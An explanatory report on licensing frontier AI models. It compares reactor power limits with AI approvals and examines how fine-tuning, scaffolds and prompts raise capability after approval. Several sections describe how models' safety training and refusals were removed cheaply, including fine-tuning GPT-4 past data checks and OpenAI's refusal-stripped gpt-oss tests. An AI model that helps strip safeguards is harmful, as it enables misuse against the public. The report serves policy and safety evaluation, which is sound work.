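# Licensing AI models whose capability grows after approval

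## What a reactor licence fixes and an AI approval leaves open

Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until a public authority has examined the case for it and given permission, usually with conditions. Governments license nuclear power stations, medicines and aircraft designs. Since about 2023, researchers and some politicians have proposed licensing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. A company would submit a finished model and could put it on the market only after the regulator had tested it or checked the company's own tests. After approval, however, other people can train the model further, connect it to tools, or write software that lets it work through long tasks alone, and the result may be more dangerous than anything the regulator examined.

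A reactor licence limits how much radioactive material an accident could release, but there is no obvious equivalent limit for an AI approval to set.

### Licensed power and fuel inventory

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under a standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment (Lutz and White, *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 2024). A power reactor's operating licence sets a maximum thermal power, the rate at which the core may produce heat. For example, the NRC's *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License No. DPR-67* allows Florida Power & Light to run its reactor at core power levels "not in excess of 3020 megawatts (thermal)".

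A cap on heat also caps the radioactive material, for a physical reason. The core makes heat by splitting heavy nuclei, and the fragments, or fission products, are most of what an accident could release. Let P be the thermal power, E the energy from one fission (about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules), y the number of nuclei of some fission product that each fission yields, and λ that product's decay rate. If one ignores the nuclei that absorb neutrons, the product's radioactivity after a running time T is

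A(T) = (yP/E) × (1 − e^(−λT))

which can never exceed yP/E. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and a yield of about 0.029. In a core running at 3,952 megawatts its activity levels off within two months or so at roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁸ becquerels (decays per second), and it stays there however long the plant runs. Caesium-137, with a half-life of thirty years, never gets near its ceiling. Its quantity follows the total energy that the operator has drawn from the fuel, so limits on the fuel matter as well as the limit on power.

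Accident analysis starts from the inventory of fission products in the core. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Reactor Source Term* defines the source term as the size and mix of the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel, expressed as fractions of the fission products in the fuel. Because a fraction cannot exceed one, the release can be no larger than what the core held when the accident began, even if every safety system in the plant fails.

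The licence turns the analysis into operating rules through an attachment, the technical specifications. The applicant must derive these from the plant's safety analysis under *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They include safety limits on process variables to protect the physical barriers around the fuel, settings at which automatic protection must act before those limits are reached, minimum performance levels for equipment, and a schedule of tests and inspections. They also list design features, such as materials and geometry, that would significantly affect safety if changed. In an NRC example, the safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that figure as the limit. An operator who exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down, find the cause, and wait for the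 Commission's authorisation before restarting.

For most existing plants, the power and fuel limits implicitly limit the radioactive inventory. For plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* makes that limit explicit. It requires technical specifications that limit the inventory itself wherever a design-basis accident could otherwise cause a release above the safety criteria.

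Operators do raise the power of their reactors, through a slow and visible procedure. According to the NRC's *Power Uprates*, the licence and the technical specifications state the power level, and the licensee may change either only after the NRC has approved an application. One example is Browns Ferry in Alabama, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs three boiling-water reactors. According to the NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2017), each unit began in the 1970s with a licence for 3,293 megawatts. The NRC allowed a first rise of 5 per cent, to 3,458 megawatts, for two units in 1998 and for the third in 2007. TVA had asked in 2004 for 3,952 megawatts, but it withdrew that request in 2014 and filed a new one in 2015. The new request listed hardware to replace, which included steam dryers, high-pressure turbine rotors and feedwater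 pumps.

The NRC (2017) announced in August of that year that it had approved the 14.3 per cent increase, after its staff had reviewed the accident evaluations and run their own confirmatory calculations. By the formula above, the ceiling on iodine-131 rose by the same percentage. Approval came thirteen years after the first request. The NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2025) records renewed licences at the same power, 3,952 megawatts per unit. Hazards outside the site, such as floods, can worsen without any action by TVA, but only TVA could have raised the power of these reactors, and it needed the NRC's approval to do so.

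### What an approval of an AI model would cover

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and they contain everything the model has learned. The company that trains the model is the original developer, and under a licensing scheme it would also be the licensee, because it would hold the approval. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface (an API), or it may publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

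The developer normally adds safeguards before release. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and decides who gets access. An approval would most plausibly cover the weights and these safeguards together, based on test results.

Those results depend on how the testers ran the model. Testers choose the scaffold, the token budget and the wording of the instructions. A scaffold is software that gives the model memory, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop in which it can act, look at the outcome and act again. The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write on one task (a token is a word or a piece of one). With a larger budget, the model can reason for longer, check its work and make more attempts. Getting a model to show the most it can do, by any of these means, is called elicitation, and two competent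 teams can get different scores from identical weights.

Third parties can do all of this too, and they can change the weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of data, such as medical records or computer code. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model that somebody else developed, whether by altering the weights, as in fine-tuning, or by building a scaffold around them. This report calls them third-party modifiers. The paper also lists techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many candidate answers so that a second model can pick the best. Such techniques, called post-training enhancements, raise performance at little cost compared with the original training.

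Williams and colleagues put the number of parties modifying AI models in the thousands in early 2025. At that time the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered copies of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which permits modification, grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A nuclear regulator has one operator to watch at each site, whereas an AI regulator would have one licensee and an unknown number of outsiders modifying the same weights, most of them for ordinary purposes.

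Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is measurable and is fixed when the original training ends. Unlike a reactor's licensed power, however, it sets no known upper limit on what people can later get the model to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

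### Capability at time t

The problem is easier to handle with some notation. The formulation is original to this text and comes from no cited work. Let M be the approved weights and S(M, e) the score that they reach, on some test of dangerous ability, under an enhancement e. An enhancement may be a single technique or a combination, and doing nothing counts as one. Let E(t) be the set of all enhancements that exist at time t, and B the budget of the modifier who worries the regulator. Then the capability of the model at time t is

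C(M, t, B) = max S(M, e), over all e in E(t) with cost(e) ≤ B

This is the best score that anyone with budget B could get from the model using the methods available at the time. Fine-tuned weights count as M with an enhancement, so M itself never changes.

Two things in the formula change over time. E(t) grows as people invent and publish techniques. Computing, data and ready-made software also get cheaper, which brings more methods within the budget. Either change can raise C without any act by the licensee. The budget need not be large to begin with. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the model's original training.

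The regulator, on the day of approval t₀, does not observe C. It observes S(M, e₀), the score under the best enhancement its testers tried, which is only a lower bound provided that e₀ lay within the budget. The distance between that score and the model's eventual capability at a later time t₁ has two parts:

C(M, t₁, B) − S(M, e₀) = [C(M, t₀, B) − S(M, e₀)] + [C(M, t₁, B) − C(M, t₀, B)]

A model's capability can exceed its approval score for two reasons. Testers may miss some of what the model can already do, which is called the elicitation gap, and its capability may grow after approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator refuses any model that scores 60 or more. Its testers get a score of 30, when a skilled outsider could already have got 45. Two years later, the same outsider gets 70. Perfect testing would have closed the 15-point elicitation gap, but the regulator would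 still have approved the model at 45. The other 25 points depended on methods that, at the time of approval, nobody had found or that were too expensive.

A model's measured capability may eventually stop rising, either because the model reaches the limit of what its weights can support or because its test score reaches 100 per cent while the underlying ability keeps improving. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can also later reduce the ways of adapting or using the model, by withdrawing fine-tuning access or blocking a particular use, but nobody can do this to copies already downloaded.

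### Adding capability, bringing it out, and removing safeguards

A modification can add capability the model lacked. Fine-tuning on specialised data may give it facts or procedures that its earlier training did not cover, and connecting it to a laboratory database gives it information its weights do not contain. A modification can also bring out capability the model already had. For example, instructing a model to reason step by step can enable it to solve problems it failed when it answered immediately. Finally, a modification can remove safeguards, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse.

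Adding a capability and bringing out one the model already has both change what the model can do as people actually run it, so both can raise C. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Williams and colleagues describe fine-tuning as often a way "to elicit specific capabilities", and a regulator who sees a higher score after fine-tuning will rarely know whether the new data taught the model something or brought out an ability it already had. This distinction also differs from the one between elicitation gap and growth. An ability brought out by a good prompt that a tester could have written on the day of approval belongs to the gap, while one brought out by a prompting method invented two years later belongs to growth, even if the weights held the ability all along.

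Removing safeguards, by contrast, changes what users can get from the model but leaves its underlying ability roughly where it was. Let U be the best score a user can reach while the safeguards hold. U cannot exceed C, and removing the safeguards raises U towards C. The experiments that Williams and colleagues review suggest that this is often cheap. Researchers undid the safety training of open models at relatively low cost while largely preserving their capabilities. One team used OpenAI's own interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on the training data. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Developers have worked on sturdier safeguards since these experiments, which date from 2023 and 2024, but a regulator who relies on refusals when approving a model has to assume that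 somebody will try to remove them.

The remedy depends on this distinction. If the danger comes from lost safeguards, a developer that hosts its own model can restore them. If C itself has risen past the acceptable level, restoring the original safeguards only hides an ability that the regulator never approved. A single modification may also both remove safeguards and raise C, as a malicious fine-tune of an open-weight model probably would.

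The resulting harm is harder to establish. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that this may be because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification. The case for acting on later growth therefore rests mainly on measured changes in capability, since there are few recorded accidents to support it.

### Where approval stands in late 2026

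Licensing frontier models before release, as nuclear reactors are licensed before operation, remains a proposal. The European Union comes closest to a general power to remove a model for safety reasons. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the weights, but they can release the models without prior approval. After release, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Act's recitals also allow for a modified model to count as a new one, although Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few of those who modify models to be covered.

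China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing before the launch of any public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, so the authorities can keep such a service off the market. They review the service, and much of the review concerns content. Elsewhere, regulators can sometimes use laws written for other purposes to keep a service off the market temporarily. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month.

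No US federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not create a licence. Williams and colleagues expected a UK bill on the most powerful models when they wrote, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill.

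Researchers writing about AI licensing recognised early that a model may change after approval. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, and warned that dangerous capabilities can appear after deployment as well as during development, with fine-tuning and tool use among the causes. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, used the US system for approving medicines as their template and were more doubtful about the fit. They noted that the regulated product is hard to define and that many separate parties shape an AI system over its life. Patients take the same molecule that a drug company submits for approval, whereas the public would use a developer's weights inside products that other firms had built, some of them years after the tests.

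## Estimating what fine-tuning can add

A regulator can estimate how much capability outsiders will add by fine-tuning a model if it has a capable team fine-tune the model first and then tests the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 with an open-weight model before releasing it. How far a regulator can rely on the estimate depends on who else can fine-tune the model, what data and money they have, and whether better methods appear later.

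### What fine-tuning changes and what it needs

In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies examples, each consisting of an input x and a desired output y. The training program measures how far the model's prediction is from y, a quantity called the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. If w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, each step is

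w ← w − η ∇L(w; x, y)

In reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning, whoever modifies the model supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, and doesn't need to supply example answers. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits work that a computer can score, such as writing code that must pass a test.

A developer can fine-tune a model without changing most of its weights. In low-rank adaptation, a table of weights W stays fixed and training produces a correction BA, the product of two long, thin tables, which is added to W when the model runs. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the correction contains 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the 67 million in W. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes this method as cheaper and less demanding of data than adjusting every weight, though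 adjusting every weight can give better results. Because the correction can be distributed as a small separate file, a regulator's check that the approved weights are intact would miss it.

Fine-tuning can require little data. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for Gemini models. Computing needs vary with the model and the goal. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that one server with eight H100 graphics processors can fine-tune a model of up to about 300 billion weights. In its 2025 trial, by contrast, OpenAI assumed a modifier who could spend millions of dollars on processor time.

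### Who can fine-tune which models

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service uploads a file of examples and adjusts a few settings. On Google's service, these include the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter added to the model, and the learning rate. Google runs the training job and hosts the tuned model on its own machines. Such a provider can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or shut down the tuned model later. Someone who has downloaded open weights can train the model privately, using any data and any method, and share the result with others.

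Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove when the weights are open. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the risk extends to any closed model whose owner offers fine-tuning access. The same paper notes that the most dangerous modifications need so little computing power that a threshold for "significant" modification would miss them.

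Customers now have less access to fine-tuning for the leading closed models. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models, and it will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

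The platform had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. Users in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reported that they could apply supervised fine-tuning only to versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only to o4-mini, both from 2025. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements. The wind-down covers the self-serve platform, so it does not rule out fine-tuning by private agreement or through another cloud company.

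Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its smaller models, generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes announcing the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon that month do not list tuning as a feature.

Open-weight models have no such limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that these models trail the leading closed models by only several months. A regulator could make the terms of a closed model's fine-tuning service a condition of approval. For an open-weight model, it has to estimate the effect of fine-tuning before release, because nobody can impose terms afterwards.

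### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that a determined attacker would modify that version before using it, so they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

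The modelled adversary had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure budget in US dollars, but could not train a model of the same class from scratch. The standard for assessing risk was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Under this framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

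The team produced one version that no longer refused, one trained further on biology with a web browser, and one trained on hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. In biology it compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse. In cybersecurity it used only o3 for comparison. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both fields. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests.

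| Test | Expert baseline | Result for gpt-oss fine-tuned in that field |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models within the margin of error |
| Tacit Knowledge: practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point above o3, comparable with Kimi K2 |
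| TroubleshootingBench: faults in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below o3, significantly above the open models |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | 22% on the virology test | Similar to o3, about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None measured | Slight gain within the margin of error, below o3 |
| Five simulated networks to attack | None measured | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

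The biology scores rose substantially, but for mixed reasons. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response simply because it refused to answer. Since Wallace and colleagues also tested the version that had only lost its refusals, a reader can split the total:

gain = [score without refusals − released score] + [score after biology training − score without refusals]

The first bracket measures lost safeguards, and the second measures ability that the further training added or brought out. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and access to the browser. Even after training on data aimed at debugging protocols, the model was still worse at it than the experts.

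Cybersecurity training had almost no effect. The original model never refused in these tests, so it had lost no points to refusals. The browser helped little because the tuned model did not try it in 74 per cent of cases and found something useful with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a precursor of o3, and more elaborate ways of choosing among attempts. None added more than four percentage points.

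Retrying did raise the success rate, slowly. The team modelled the chance of solving a puzzle within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p reflects the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that fail in the same way. From the fitted curve they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that while searching public code for flaws, but repeated failures against a live system would risk discovery.

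Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, without significantly advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, after which OpenAI released the weights.

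### Why the result is not a ceiling

In the notation introduced earlier, OpenAI measured S(M, e₀) with an unusually strong e₀. This raises the lower bound on what the model can do, so a regulator should prefer this measurement to a test of the released version. It is still a lower bound, though the paper's title refers to the worst case and its introduction to the "ceiling" for misuse.

Wallace and colleagues list ways a modifier might do better than they did. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with many cryptography puzzles and no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic. They did not repeat the early, large-scale phase of training with the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some scores had margins of error several points wide, and most tests used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous work.

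METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, provided the most important outside check. It reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and counted 9 of METR's 17 as adopted. By METR's tally, OpenAI carried out 5 of the 7 suggestions for stronger elicitation but only 2 of the 6 for additional tests.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High biological capability. OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasons for them. o3, the model that gpt-oss had to stay below, was already close to High and had passed the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell whether a few points of missed elicitation would have changed the classification.

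The study also excluded modifiers with more resources than the adversary it imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from those weights and benefit from the start-up's work without having its resources. OpenAI's budget limit applies to a single modifier, so it doesn't account for capability that builds up through a series of them.

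OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. That strengthens the case that this release made little difference. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small improvements could bring open-weight models to High without any single release appearing to be the cause. A regulator that judges each application by its marginal risk would therefore also need an absolute limit.

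Finally, the measurement dates from 2025. OpenAI will retire o3, the main model used for comparison, on 11 December 2026, but people can keep fine-tuning downloaded copies of gpt-oss with new methods and data as they appear.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built software that outsiders can use to test open-weight models before and after the removal of safeguards. Its central measure multiplies two numbers. Accuracy (a) is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or cyber attacks. Compliance (c) is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in the product:

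safety gap = (a × c after removal) − (a × c before removal)

They applied it to Meta's Llama-3 models, which have 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 to about 85 per cent. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. At compliance rates of 5 and 95 per cent, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest Llama model and 0.77 for the largest. The actual rates varied, but the gap widened with scale in both families.

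Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the gap does not measure capability added after approval. The larger models were more capable all along, but refusals hid most of that capability. The exception was the Llama model with 70 billion weights, which complied with dangerous requests far more often than the others even before anyone altered it. A regulator who looked only at released versions would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion.

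Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families cannot establish a general pattern, and that these models had ordinary safeguards but none designed to resist tampering. The product is also a proxy that multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by accuracy on harmless ones, so it would overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

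The toolkit's models and gpt-oss are now old, and comparable published tests on newer open-weight models are hard to find. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) adds that harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model can help train a different model that lacks safeguards. The open models in that study are also old, dating from 2024. According to the Singapore Consensus, it was still unclear in August 2026 how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

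### Where fine-tuning adds little

Good training examples are often scarcer than computing power. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for outputs that are fairly simple and easy to define, such as sorting documents or extracting names. Many dangerous tasks are longer and harder to grade, and few people have records of them done well. Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The need for expertise is less of an obstacle to a specialist firm or a state, which may also have data that the original developer never saw.

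Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the training. In the Llama-3 tests, the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions usually rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, even though their multiple-choice accuracy held up. The loss was smaller in larger models. OpenAI's team kept the general abilities of gpt-oss largely intact, so a regulator should not count on this damage to stop a skilled person from modifying a large model.

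The cybersecurity result suggests that fine-tuning adds less when a developer has already trained a model heavily for a task. By the same reasoning, it should add more when the developer has deliberately held knowledge back, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the early training of gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues inferred that restoring the data might bring no quick gain. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, reports an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than baseline methods applied after the early training did. Removing hazardous text is a different measure from halving general biology data, and only the removal made the capabilities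 much harder to add.

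## Estimating what tools, scaffolds and prompts can add

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights, by altering its instructions, the tools it can use or the software that runs it. To estimate the effect, a regulator can test the same weights M under two set-ups, e₁ and e₂, and compare S(M, e₁) with S(M, e₂). In published comparisons, the gain ranges from zero to 80 percentage points and seems to depend largely on what the plainer set-up left out.

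### How a scaffold works

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. By itself it cannot run a program or open a web page, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a software bug. The scaffold sends the model an instruction that describes the task, the available tools and the format for replies. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to run the software's tests. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the model's input for the next call. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or its token budget runs out. Researchers call this basic loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

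The prompt affects a model's score even when the task stays the same. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) compared nine ways of writing coloured-grid puzzles as text. The solver must infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples, and a poor choice of text format reduced performance by about 10 per cent. Prescribing how the model should reason also made results worse, because its attempts became too similar.

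Changes to the rest of the loop can matter more. IT之家's *只改一处代码，谷歌 AI 智能体优化 Harness 后任务成功率提升 8 倍*, a Chinese news report, describes a 2026 experiment in which Google researchers let an AI model edit a bare 142-line coding scaffold, keeping only the edits that passed a check. Edits to memory, control of the loop, tools and error recovery raised the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 programming tasks from 5 to 40 per cent. Edits to a file of written rules alone lowered it to 2.5 per cent, which is one success instead of two. The starting scaffold must have been poor, so much of the gain probably came from repairing it, although an AI model did the repairs.

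Tools let a model do things it cannot do in text alone, such as running a program that checks thousands of cases exactly. Land ran every method on 130 puzzle items. Seven were solved only by attempts that wrote code, six only by attempts that worked from a picture, and two only by attempts in plain text.

Because the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold must resend the record of earlier steps each time. When the record grows too long for the model's input, the scaffold must either drop the oldest part or replace it with a shorter version (compaction). On a task with hundreds of steps, what the scaffold keeps can determine whether the agent repeats its mistakes.

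A scaffold can also reject a result and make the model try again. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the code passes its tests and a second agent approves it.

Finally, a scaffold can collect several answers and choose among them. Its score is then

score = (share of items with at least one correct candidate) × (share of those items on which it picks a correct one)

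Land's system produced up to 29 candidate answers for each item. On the public test, at least one candidate was correct for 144 of 167 items, or 86 per cent. The system was allowed two guesses per item, and it chose them by asking a model three times to compare the reasoning behind all the candidates. It picked a correct answer for 127 of the 144 items, or 88 per cent, seven more than if it had chosen the most common answers. It solved one more item by combining parts of several wrong answers.

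### The ARC-AGI-3 comparison

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness (scaffold) and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

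The Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, but ARC Prize published results for every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
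|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter runs cost less at every setting, so extra spending on computing cannot explain the gain. At high effort, the full test cost $18,817 with the adapter and $40,705 without it. The adapter scores are close to 100, so the test may understate the difference.

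OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a gain of the same kind.

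ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. That interface supplies all the information needed to solve the games and leaves the model to decide what to write down. If each model ran with its own company's software, a difference in scores might come from the software. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the set-up describes only one testing configuration. Only 21 per cent of the full papers on reasoning models that they audited disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

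A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs the higher figure, since someone trying to get the most from Astra would not choose a harness that discards its reasoning. OpenAI was already using both features in its own products in July, before Astra's release. The gain is therefore part of the elicitation gap rather than growth after approval, and a tester who followed OpenAI's advice to customers would have found it.

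ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from an outside partner that lets the model execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added separate programs for combat and for dealing with moving guards. An outsider who supplies only a place to run code may therefore also get specialised tools, because the model writes them.

### Land's system and the AI co-mathematician

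OpenAI designed the features behind Astra's gain, whereas Land, a solo researcher, built a scaffold over several months in late 2025 with help from AI coding tools. The system sent each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 ARC Prize announced that the system had a verified score of 72.9 per cent on non-public puzzles. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 per cent and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6 per cent. Land also compares the system with a "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0 per cent, but the leaderboard lists that score under another outside scaffold, built by the company Poetiq.

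The system uses three models, so it does not strictly test what can be added to one set of weights. But GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, so the 20-point lead over GPT-5.2 alone gives a rough idea of what the system added. Part of that lead came from paying for more attempts, as the system cost $38.99 per puzzle and GPT-5.2 alone cost $1.90. In the official run, a privacy setting disabled tool calls, so the models could not run and correct their own code. With tool calls enabled, Land measured 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles, but had used those puzzles to tune the system.

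Land had developed the design on earlier models, then assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and submitted it on the 15th. Running it on all the public puzzles cost about $2,400, and the source code is public. Anyone who keeps a scaffold like this ready can apply it to a newly approved model within weeks, and a regulator can apply one before approving the model.

The AI co-mathematician shows a similar gain on a different kind of task. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of 50 problems that professional mathematicians designed as short research projects. Zheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the system solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems (48 per cent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19 per cent. Epoch AI, the research organisation that tests models on the benchmark, entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them.

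The system uses commercial models with no special training. A coordinating agent divides the project into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code or draft proofs, and every reviewer has to approve a report before the system counts it as complete. On a separate set of problems, Zheng and colleagues could see where this setup helped. In one case the system turned a question about tilings into a logic problem that an existing program could solve, while the plain models attempted a much harder theoretical argument.

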